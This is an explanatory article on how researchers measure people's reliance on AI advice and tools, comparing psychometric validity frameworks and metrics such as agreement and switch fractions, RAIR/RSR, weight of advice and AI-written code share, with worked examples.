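# Validity and reliability of measures of human reliance on AI systems

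## What it takes to justify a measure of reliance

Reliance on an AI system is the extent to which a person's decision or work depends on the system's output. A doctor who changes a diagnosis because a program disagreed with it has relied on the program, and so has a student who hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote. Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people take an AI's advice, estimating how much of a job people passed to it, or asking people directly. The score from each method needs a justification, because a count of accepted suggestions or a set of questionnaire answers may have little to do with how far a person's work depended on the AI.

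The tools for that justification come from psychology, where people have argued since the start of the twentieth century about what test scores mean. Two words carry most of the argument. Validity is about whether a score means what its users take it to mean. Reliability is about how much of the difference between one score and another is real and how much is measurement error. (The reliability of a score has no connection with reliance on a machine beyond the likeness of the words.)

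### Reliance, trust, use and dependence

Researchers often measure a related concept, most often trust, instead of reliance. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery, states that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the act. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

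Lee and See define trust as an attitude. The most widely accepted definition at the time of their review, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Under both definitions, trust is distinct from the act of relying, so a trust questionnaire does not measure reliance.

Frequency of use is easy to record but is a misleading measure of reliance. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares two programmers who may end up with much the same code. One asks the AI tool to do the entire task. The other splits the task up, asks about the parts and checks each answer. The second programmer may well send more messages, but the first relies more on the tool.

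Dependence concerns what happens to a person over months, especially when the tool is no longer available. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) distinguishes instrumental reliance, the use of a language model to offload thinking and carry out tasks, from instrumental dependence, in which people need the model for tasks they could once do alone. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgement on one occasion, and overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the machine for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. Some questionnaires are closer to clinical measures. For example, the Generative AI Dependency Scale, which Verí (2026) reviews in *Beyond AI Literacy*,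 covers preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal.

A scale's name does not reliably show which of these it measures, so anyone choosing a scale has to read its items. For example, *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) describes the six items on instrumental dependency as an assessment of "habitual reliance" on language models for memory, decisions and routine tasks.

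Use, trust, dependence and reliance can each be highest in a different person. Suppose four people in an office answer customers' letters with access to the same chatbot. Anna opens it for every letter, reads the draft, finds it stiff and writes her own from scratch. Ben thinks the drafts are careless, but he sends them unchanged because his manager allows him five minutes a letter. Carla trusts the chatbot a great deal but seldom uses it, because logging in takes longer than writing the letter. Dev uses it once a week, for the complaints in Spanish. He used to write those replies himself, but now he puts them off and worries when the chatbot is down. Anna would rank at or near the top in a log of sessions, Carla would score highest on a trust questionnaire, and Dev would score highest on a dependency scale. Ben relies on the chatbot most over the week's letters, though he would readily go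 back to writing his own if he had the time.

Whether Ben relies too much is a separate question, and the answer depends on a standard. Overreliance is more reliance than the standard calls for, and underreliance is less, so neither term has a definite meaning until the standard is stated. Ibrahim and colleagues base theirs on what the system can do, so people overrely when they accept wrong outputs or delegate decisions they should have kept. Raees and Papangelis found that even specialists don't agree. The 22 experiments they examined on appropriate reliance were based on three different views of what the term means.

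### Content, construct and criterion validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to work out what researchers should establish about a psychological test before publishing it. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which gave the field much of its vocabulary. The paper lists four kinds of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Predictive and concurrent studies both compare the test with an outside criterion, which is measured later in predictive studies and at about the same time in concurrent ones. Later writers usually merge these two as criterion validity, which leaves three kinds.

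Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers everything it is meant to measure and nothing else. Cronbach and Meehl treat it as largely a matter of deduction, in which the tester defines a universe of relevant items and samples from it systematically. For reliance, that universe would have to include accepting a suggestion, letting the tool plan the work, and skipping a check one would otherwise have made, so a score based only on accepted suggestions covers just part of it.

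A measure has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside standard or predict an outcome that matters. The tester need not care about the test behaviour itself. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who has no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks but uses a block test because it may predict something useful. Similarly, a software firm might use a reliance score only because it predicted which programmers would later fail to understand their own code.

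Construct validity is the degree to which scores behave as the theory of the thing measured predicts. A construct is an attribute that can't be observed directly, such as anxiety, and Cronbach and Meehl illustrate how to gather evidence that a test measures one. Suppose a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. That figure is enough if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they also have to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Suppose the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition now looks unlikely, and anxiety fairly likely. A reliance measure needs similar evidence that its scores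 rise in conditions that make people rely more on tools and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes.

The categories are easy to misapply. Padmakumar and colleagues, who estimate the share of work steps that a person saved by using an AI tool, present their evidence under all three headings. Under criterion validity, they compare programmers with short and long deadlines, because earlier research links time pressure to heavier reliance. Cronbach and Meehl would have called this construct validation. They discuss Thurstone and Chave's scale of attitudes towards the church, on which church members and non-churchgoers scored differently. Churchgoing was not the standard for the attitude, but finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale. Similarly, a deadline is expected to affect reliance but is not a standard for measuring it. The experiment is a good one, but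 the word "criterion" may lead readers to think that the measure was compared with an independent measurement of reliance, which nobody had.

### Does validity belong to the score or to the test?

By the 1990s the three-part scheme had powerful critics. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called it "fragmented and incomplete", partly because it treats the types of validity as substitutes and so lets a test's makers establish one and stop. He combined them into a single broad concept of construct validity with six aspects. Two are familiar, namely content and external relations with other measures. The other four are the processes by which people produce their responses, the internal structure of the scores, how far results generalise, and the consequences of using the scores. On his account, validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score. He also used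 "score" for any summary of regular behaviour, including work samples and observers' records, so the same rules apply to a log of someone's dealings with a chatbot as to an intelligence test.

Messick's two main threats to validity are a practical starting point for evaluating any reliance measure. They are construct underrepresentation, where the measure is too narrow, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than reliance affects the score. The share of a person's final answers that match the AI's advice has both problems. It leaves out any planning or checking the person gave up, and it counts a match as reliance even when the person would have given the same answer anyway.

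The profession's official guidance moved the same way. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly issue the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and Testing Standards' *History of the Standards* lists their joint editions from 1966 to 2014. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends this wording because it keeps interpretation and use together as one idea and carries forward reforms of the 1970s that rejected a separate type of validity for each type of test. On this view, the claim that a reliance measure "is valid" is incomplete unless it specifies the interpretation and use. The evidence might support using the measure to compare two versions of a product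 but not to decide which employees need retraining.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden thought this was a mistake. *The concept of validity* (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, validity is a fact about how the test works, much as a thermometer responds to heat whatever anyone does with the reading. The evidence testers collect is only their means of finding out whether the test is valid.

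The two camps would ask for mostly the same experiments in a reliance study, but they disagree about misuse. If a firm fires people because of a sound reliance score, Messick would weigh that consequence in judging the score's validity, while Borsboom and colleagues would consider it a wrongful use of a valid test. Their first condition is also hard to establish for reliance. A person may rely heavily on a chatbot for tax questions and ignore it about cooking, and it is far from obvious that a single quantity, "this person's reliance", explains both. A measure limited to one kind of task therefore requires less evidence on this point than one that ranks people's reliance in general.

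### Reliability, and why it is not enough

Classical test theory, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work of 1904, starts from a simple equation:

observed score = true score + error

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) add up in the same way, and reliability is the true part of the total:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

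Revelle and Condon stress in *Reliability from α to ω* that reliability depends on who takes a test, where and when, as well as on the test itself. For example, if a group's reliance scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a variance of 0.04, of which 0.01 is error, the true variance is 0.03 and the reliability is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. People who all work under one manager and the same deadlines differ less from one another, so their true variance might be only 0.01. If the error variance stayed at 0.01, the reliability of the same measure would drop to 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.50.

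They also warn against reading too much into the phrase "true score". A true score is the average a person would get over many repetitions, so it includes whatever the instrument picks up consistently, relevant or not. If the first group's measure were the time each person keeps a chatbot window open, 0.01 of the 0.03 of true variance might come from reliance and 0.02 from an unrelated habit of never closing windows. Reliability would still be 0.75, but reliance would account for only a quarter of the variance in the scores.

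*Designing Psychometric Measures for LLMs* (Benosman, 2025) reports the same pattern in tests given to a chatbot rather than to people. Benosman gave ChatGPT-4o three tests of racial bias under 500 simulated personalities. Repeat runs of the same test correlated at 0.855, 0.997 and 1, but the correlation between different tests was below 0.25. Random error cannot explain such low correlations between tests this repeatable, so the three can hardly all be good measures of the same thing. The correlations do not show which test is at fault, or whether the problem is the idea of a single "bias".

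### Why reliance has no gold standard

A gold standard is a reference measurement that everyone accepts as correct. For reliance, it would have to compare what a person did with the AI to what the same person would have done on the same task without it, but only one of these ever happens. If someone sends a letter identical to a chatbot's draft, we can't tell from the letter whether they copied the draft or would have written the same words anyway.

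This problem is common in psychology, and Cronbach and Meehl describe construct validation as the method for cases in which no available criterion is fully adequate. Their example of the thermometer gives some reason for patience. It was first judged against the human sense of hot and cold, a very poor standard. People came to trust it because its readings agreed roughly with that sense, varied less between observers, and followed regular laws. Physicists later developed a theory of heat that explained why.

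### Who needs the scores

The demand for measures of reliance comes from settings where uncaught AI errors do damage. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a brief with six court cases that a language model had invented, and they describe similar risks for doctors who follow a mistaken AI diagnosis and programmers who accept insecure code. They argue that regulators cannot act on overreliance without precise measures of when and where it occurs, and they attribute the limited evidence of harm so far partly to the lack of valid measures. The second argument is fair, but without valid measures nobody can say whether overreliance is rare or common.

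The requirements for a score depend on who will use it and for what. Padmakumar and colleagues envisage people who want to reflect on their own habits, and designers who want a signal that their product encourages too much delegation. A designer comparing two interfaces needs only group averages and can tolerate considerable error in individual scores. An employer deciding who needs training can't tolerate that much error, because the decision is about individuals. The employer also can't assume that self-ratings reflect performance. Pooling three studies of AI literacy, a related subject, Verí found a correlation of only .055 between people's self-ratings and their test results, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but the result does not support using self-ratings in place of tested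 performance. A regulator has the hardest task, because a legal limit on reliance would need scores that are comparable across products and a defensible threshold for excessive reliance.

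## Measures of whether people follow AI advice

In most experiments on reliance, an AI system recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Many use a two-stage design, where people answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. Others use a concurrent design, which shows the advice along with the task and records only one answer. Researchers have many formulas for turning these records into a score, and the choice of formula can change which of two people ranks higher.

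An invented example shows how this happens. Person A and Person B each judge the same 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and the AI is right about 80 of them. Before either person sees the advice, their answers compare with the AI's as follows:

| Initial answers | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 58 | 74 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 16 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 6 |
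| Both wrong | 8 | 4 |

Working alone, Person A gets 70 reviews right and Person B gets 90. Both keep their answer when the AI agrees with them and switch to its answer half the time when it disagrees, whether or not the AI is right. Person A switches 17 times, 11 to correct advice and 6 to wrong advice. Person B switches 11 times, 3 to correct advice and 8 to wrong advice. Person A ends with 75 correct answers and Person B with 85.

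### Agreement and switching

The two simplest measures ignore whether anyone was right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used both in an experiment in which 249 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. One is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's advice / all final answers

Person A's final answers match the AI's advice at a rate of 0.83, from 66 cases where they agreed from the start and 17 where Person A switched to the advice. Person B's rate is 0.89, from 78 initial agreements and 11 switches. Person B looks more reliant only because a skilled person and a good AI often reach the same answer independently. This is what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

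The agreement fraction is still popular, partly because a firm can compute it from ordinary logs, without people's initial answers or an answer key. It is useful for measuring how often the final decision matches the AI's recommendation.

The switch fraction counts only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

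This gives 17/34 for Person A and 11/22 for Person B, so both score 0.50, but the match is partly luck. Suppose both became more discerning and still switched to correct advice half of the time, but to wrong advice only a quarter of the time. Person A would then switch 11 + 3 = 14 times in 34 disagreements, a score of 0.41, and Person B would switch 3 + 4 = 7 times in 22, a score of 0.32. Both would still respond to advice in the same way, but Person B would have less reason to switch because the advice is wrong in a larger share of their disagreements. This difference in advice doesn't affect the switch fraction if people switch to correct and wrong advice at the same rate, but otherwise it does.

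### Overreliance and underreliance as counts of errors

The commonest standard for too much or too little reliance is whether the advice was correct. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, call this the traditional view. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as overreliance, rejecting a correct one counts as underreliance, and everything else counts as appropriate. As rates, these are:

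overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

In one example, an AI gives 20 wrong recommendations and 80 correct ones. Person A ends up agreeing with 14 of the wrong ones, an overreliance of 0.70, and Person B with 12, an overreliance of 0.60. But Person A had already made 8 of those 14 mistakes before seeing the advice, and gave up a correct answer only 6 times, while Person B did so 8 times. Underreliance has the same defect of depending on how often people were right before they saw the advice. Person A rejects 11 of the 80 correct recommendations (0.14) and Person B rejects 3 (0.04), although both reject half of the correct recommendations that contradict their initial answers.

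Casolin and colleagues point out that a study with a single AI-supported answer can't separate true reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. The traditional rates are therefore poor measures of a person's susceptibility to advice. They are better suited to safety questions, such as how many of an AI's errors get past a hospital's doctors. For that question, it doesn't matter whether a doctor was misled or would have made the same mistake alone.

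Overreliance isn't always calculated with this formula, either. Raees and Papangelis describe the traditional view above in the body of their review, but their appendix defines overreliance as the number of correct initial answers that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. By that formula, Person A scores 6/34, or 0.18, and Person B scores 8/22, or 0.36, which reverses their order.

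### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores that leave out every case in which the AI merely confirms the person's first answer. They give two reasons. If the initial answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. And if someone abandons an answer that the AI shared, it is doubtful whether the result has anything to do with reliance. The scores use the disagreements in which one side was right:

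RAIR (relative AI reliance) = wrong initial answers changed to correct advice / wrong initial answers that met correct advice

RSR (relative self-reliance) = correct initial answers kept against wrong advice / correct initial answers that met wrong advice

Person A has a RAIR of 11/22 and an RSR of 6/12. Person B has a RAIR of 3/6 and an RSR of 8/16. All four scores are 0.50, as they should be for two people who treat advice identically. RAIR and RSR together make up what Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view.

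Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone, because a person who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never switches has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. It is more useful to compare RAIR with 1 − RSR, the rate of switching to wrong advice. If the two rates are equal, as they are for Persons A and B, the person is no better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the scores in an experiment in which 200 people each classified 16 hotel reviews, with advice from a program that correctly classified half of the selected reviews. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the program.

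| | RAIR | RSR | Switching to wrong advice (1 − RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.59% | 71.87% | 28.13% |
| Advice with highlights | 38.87% | 69.45% | 30.55% |

The first group's RSR was high because its members seldom switched to the AI's advice. They switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time and to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, so they were hardly distinguishing between the two. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

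The highlights raised RAIR (p = 0.05) and had no significant effect on RSR (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues concluded from this that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI. The gap between the two switching rates widened by about 7 percentage points, but each of the four percentages has a standard error of about 3 points, so the standard error of that change is around 6 points if the errors are independent. The highlights may well have helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the two separate tests.

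RAIR and RSR also do not show whether the advice did any good. That depends on how many disagreements of each kind a person meets:

change in correct answers = RAIR × cases where only the AI was right − (1 − RSR) × cases where only the person was right

For Person A this is 11 − 6 = +5, and for Person B it is 3 − 8 = −5. Person A gains and Person B loses even though they have the same RAIR and RSR, so a study that reports these scores should also report accuracy before and after the advice.

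When a task has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas exclude this case. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, include it in a score with the same name as Schemmer's. They gave people five-option questions from an American law school admission test and counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, arguing that the person gained nothing and would have learned more by working alone. They counted staying with the original wrong answer as correct self-reliance.

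The choice of definition can change the score considerably. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice in ten cases, and the person's initial answer differs from the advice each time. The initial answer is correct in four cases, and the person keeps it in three of them. It is wrong in the other six, and the person keeps it in two. RSR is 3/4 = 0.75 by the original definition and 5/10 = 0.50 by Bo and colleagues' definition. Cases where the person and the AI gave different wrong answers were common in Bo and colleagues' data. They report that always picking the better of the two answers would have been right 62.1% of the time, so both were wrong in 37.9% of cases. The person and the AI agreed in only 12.9% of all cases, so they must have given different wrong answers in at least a quarter of the total.

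Bo and colleagues also combine the two rates into a single number, the appropriate reliance ratio, which is RAIR (which they call relative LLM reliance) divided by 1 − RSR. A value of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, and higher values mean that they distinguish better between the two. The ratio does not show how much people rely on advice overall. Someone who follows 90% of good advice and 60% of bad advice scores 1.5, and so does someone who follows 30% and 20%.

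Excluding confirmed answers also weakens content validity. It removes 66 of Person A's 100 decisions and 78 of Person B's, and some of those may have involved reliance. If Person A had doubts about one of the 8 shared mistakes and dropped them on seeing that the AI agreed, no formula based on disagreements could capture that. The remaining sample can also be very small. In the study by He and colleagues, each batch of six puzzles included two wrong recommendations, so a person's RSR for a batch was based on at most two cases, which makes individual scores noisy.

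### The technology-dominance view

Cabitza and colleagues proposed another scheme in 2023, based on how far technology dominates a person's decisions, for better or worse. As Casolin and colleagues describe it, the scheme names all eight combinations of right and wrong in the initial answer, the advice and the final answer. The names can mislead readers who know the other schemes. For example, switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance" in this scheme, but the traditional view calls it appropriate. "Over-reliance" here means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, and the adjective means that doing so turned out well or badly.

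The scheme's two scores are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases in which it occurred divided by the number in which it did not, with both counted over all N cases:

automation bias = odds of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice / odds of keeping a correct answer against wrong advice

detrimental algorithmic aversion = odds of keeping a wrong answer against correct advice / odds of giving up a wrong answer for correct advice

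An automation bias above 1 means the AI tends to draw people away from correct answers, and an algorithmic aversion below 1 means it tends to draw them away from wrong ones. Persons A and B score exactly 1 on both, so these measures, like RAIR and RSR, do not distinguish between them.

N is a problem because it includes the cases in which the person and the AI agreed. Suppose someone gives up 3 correct answers after wrong advice and keeps 9. Among 100 cases, the automation bias is (3/97) / (9/91) = 0.31. Among 20 cases, it is (3/17) / (9/11) = 0.22. RSR is 0.75 both times. Two studies can therefore report different automation bias even if people responded to wrong advice in the same way, because agreement was more common in one of them. Both ratios are also undefined when the outcome in the denominator never occurs, which is quite possible for one person in a short experiment.

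The scheme's main advantage is that it has a category for every case, including one that the appropriateness view leaves out, in which a person is right, learns that the AI agrees, and then changes to a wrong answer. But the two scores use the extra categories only as part of N.

### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results. Ten used the traditional view, two used the dominance view, and ten used the appropriateness view, even though it dates only from 2023.

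Individual measures overlap more than the views do. Sixteen of the studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR. Underreliance, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction each appeared in 8. Five studies used accuracy under initial disagreement, the share of initially disputed cases that the person finally gets right. Persons A and B both score 0.50 on this measure as well. The figures for agreement and switching probably understate how common those measures are in the wider field, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that used no other measure of reliance.

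A study that reports overreliance but not underreliance can make an intervention look successful when people have merely stopped following the AI's advice. Bo and colleagues found something close to this when they tested three changes to a chatbot's advice on the law school questions. Two of the changes significantly increased RSR but also appeared to reduce the use of good advice, though not significantly.

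The 22 studies also covered a narrow range of people and tasks. Twenty recruited lay participants, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Nearly all the tasks involved picking from a fixed set of answers, and only one study included decisions about a numerical value. The evidence for these measures therefore comes mainly from non-experts choosing between options on a screen. A doctor using a diagnostic system at work has more knowledge, more at stake and more chance to learn the system's weaknesses. Chatbots pose a different problem because a draft letter or project plan often has no single correct version, and people seldom accept or reject it whole.

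### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who first guesses that a jar holds 500 beans, hears 700 from the AI and settles on 600 has a weight of 100/200 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. Calculating the weight doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but this also means it can't distinguish wise from foolish reliance. The measure also captures partial influence, which a count of switches would miss.

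The weight becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial guess, because the denominator is the difference between them. If both are 600, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If they are close, small changes can produce large weights. A person who moves from 600 to 610 has a weight of 10/200 = 0.05 when the advice is 800, but 10/2 = 5 when the advice is 602. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, in which 400 people estimated the contents of jars, one participant went from 600 to 4,480 after the chatbot suggested 544. The weight is 3,880 / −56, or about −69.3. One such value can outweigh many ordinary ones in an average.

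Researchers handle extreme weights in several ways, all of which affect the result. Bo and colleagues dropped weights with a magnitude above 5. Others clip the weights, changing anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Clipping limits the extremes, but it erases the difference between ignoring advice and moving away from it. It also introduces a bias. For example, a person might ignore the advice but waver a little between the first answer and the second. The initial guess is 600, the advice is 620, and the final answer is 610 half of the time and 590 the other half. The weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly average to zero. After clipping, they are 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25, as if the person gave the advice a quarter of the weight.

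In 2024 Rebholz, Biella and Hütter proposed estimating the weight by regression instead. In its simplest form, the model treats the final answer as a blend of the other two numbers:

final = (1 − w) × initial + w × advice + error

In the regression model, a person's movement (final − initial) equals w, the weight they give the advice, times the distance to the advice (advice − initial), plus error. The usual least-squares estimate of w is the sum of distance × movement over all trials, divided by the sum of the squared distances. Trials with zero distance therefore add nothing to either sum, and trials with very small distances add almost nothing. A mixed-effects version of the model allows w to vary between people and between tasks.

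The following four trials show the difference:

| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 700 | 600 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 800 | 600 | 0.5 |
| 900 | 600 | 750 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 590 | 640 | −4.0 |

The person moved halfway to the advice three times and moved away from it once, when it was almost identical to the first guess. The average weight is −0.63, which suggests that the person actively avoided the advice. A cutoff at a magnitude of 5 would not remove the extreme weight that makes the average negative. Clipping the weights gives an average of 0.38. Regression gives 0.50 (144,600 / 290,100), which is a fair description of what the person did.

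An extreme final answer can still distort a regression estimate. If the jump from 600 to 4,480 replaces the fourth trial, the estimate of w falls to −0.25. That is far better than the average of the four ratios, about −17, but it still misrepresents the other three trials. Whichever method they use, researchers need to check for typing errors and careless answers, preferably with a rule they set before seeing the data.

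An average weight can also be far from most people's individual weights. Most of the distributions in Bo and colleagues' experiment had two peaks, with many people near 0 and many near 1. Such a group can average 0.5 even if few people moved about halfway toward the AI's advice.

Turning the weight into a yes-or-no measure also requires choosing a threshold above which a trial counts as reliance. Bo and colleagues tried three thresholds, after excluding trials in which the initial guess was already close to the advice. They counted 79.7% of trials as reliance with a threshold of 0.01, 60.7% with 0.5, and 32.7% with 0.99. The threshold also affected their conclusions. When the chatbot gave the steps of its calculation without the final number, measured resistance to bad advice was significantly higher with the two lower thresholds but not with the highest.

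Bad advice also needs a different definition when the task is to estimate a number, because hardly any estimate is exactly right. Bo and colleagues compared the advice with the person's own first guess. If a jar holds 856 jellybeans, advice of 600 is poor, but it is closer than a guess of 400. Someone who guessed 400 and then moves to 600 has benefited from relying on the AI, even though the AI was wrong.

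### One answer or two

The switch fraction, RAIR, RSR, the dominance scores and the weight of advice all require an initial answer, so researchers cannot calculate them in a concurrent design. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 18 used only designs with two or more stages, two used only a concurrent design, and two used both.

| Measure | Initial answer needed? | Answer key needed? | Person A | Person B |
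|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | no | no | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Switch fraction | yes | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Final accuracy | no | yes | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Traditional overreliance | no | yes | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Traditional underreliance | no | yes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| RAIR and RSR | yes | yes | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Automation bias (odds ratio) | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Persons A and B get the same score on every measure that uses the initial answer and different scores on every measure that doesn't. The argument for two-stage studies is that the initial answer serves as a proxy for what the person would have done without the AI. Bo and colleagues add that giving an initial answer makes crowd workers engage with a task they have no stake in, and that one-stage studies can produce artificially high overreliance.

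Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) used the concurrent design in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. They argue that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgement before they see the AI's advice. They also argue that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, so asking for one first can change the behaviour being studied. A two-stage experiment matches the situation of a student who tries a problem before consulting a chatbot better than that of a loan officer whose screen opens with a recommendation.

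Schoeffer and colleagues also show how much a concurrent study of binary decisions can recover. Three figures are enough to work out how often people followed correct and wrong advice: the AI's accuracy, the share of advice that people followed, and the accuracy of their final decisions. The key step is:

correct advice followed = (AI accuracy + share followed + final accuracy − 1) / 2

For Person A, this is (0.80 + 0.83 + 0.75 − 1) / 2 = 0.69, so Person A followed correct advice in 69 of the 100 decisions. The other 14 of the 83 pieces of advice that Person A followed must have been wrong. A reader can do the same calculation for a published experiment that reports only the three totals.

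The totals matter because people who follow the same amount of advice can differ widely in accuracy. In Schoeffer and colleagues' example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it in 7 of 10. The person's final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. They describe overreliance as following a larger share of the advice than is correct. By that standard, Person A, who follows 83% of the advice, and Person B, who follows 89%, both overrely on an AI that is right 80% of the time. Person B overrelies more, which is the opposite of their order under the traditional rate.

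In this framework, quality is where the final accuracy falls between the worst and the best possible for that amount of following. Person A's accuracy could have been anywhere from 63% to 97% and was 75%, which gives a quality of 0.35. Person B's could have been from 69% to 91% and was 85%, which gives 0.73. These scores describe the final decisions fairly, since Person B let fewer errors through. But the difference comes from what Person B already knew about the reviews, so a researcher who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that Person B was better at evaluating advice.

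In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants gave one answer per car, and the study counted a correct answer as appropriate reliance. Answers were correct 61.8% of the time among people who saw only the AI's verdict and 66.9% among those who also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications.

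Mishra and colleagues analyzed correct and wrong advice separately and found that the extra information led people to follow correct advice more often, 77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%, but to reject wrong advice less often, 35.4% instead of 43.8%. It had mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI, rather than teaching them when to rely on it. Agreeing more often raises the score for appropriate reliance when the AI is usually right. A participant who accepted every recommendation without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, higher than the average in any of the experiment's four groups.

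## Measures of how much work people hand over

Formulas based on accepted and rejected advice only work if a person accepts or rejects a whole answer at an identifiable moment. Programming tools log acceptances, but these records can be misleading. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type and inserts it when they press a key. A programmer may accept a suggestion only because code is easier to read once it is in the file, or may accept several lines one by one and then judge them together. In both cases, the programmer checks and edits the code after the log has recorded an acceptance. The log also omits the effort of wording a request to get a useful result.

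In a long conversation, someone planning a trip may ask a chatbot a dozen questions, and many of the replies won't correspond to anything in the final itinerary. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, point out that such replies are hard to evaluate one at a time, and that a mistake in the finished work is hard to trace to the reply that caused it. People can also use the argument of a chatbot's draft without keeping any of its sentences, which is neither accepting nor rejecting the draft.

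### Shares of text, code and time

One alternative is to measure how much of the finished product came from the AI. For essays, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) uses this ratio:

AI share = AI-suggested characters in the final essay / all characters in the final essay

Unlike a count of acceptances, the share of a document's text that came from the AI falls if the writer later deletes accepted text. But this share is 0 for a writer who gets the thesis and outline from the AI and then types every word.

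The share of AI-written code has the same gap, because it can be zero even when programmers use the AI heavily. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves. The agent wrote at least 99% of the code that programmers committed (saved to the project's permanent record) in 41.1% of sessions, and none of it in 25.0%. In the latter sessions, programmers still used the agent to understand code and find bugs. The agent's median cost in these sessions was $1.33 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 in sessions where both the agent and the programmer wrote code.

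Calculating the share also requires knowing who wrote each line. Baumann and colleagues had session logs, but many researchers have to infer authorship from traces in the code's history. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that, of 200 proposed software changes that a dataset had classed as human work, 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or its description. The true figure may be higher, because AI help on a programmer's own computer does not always leave a trace in the submitted change.

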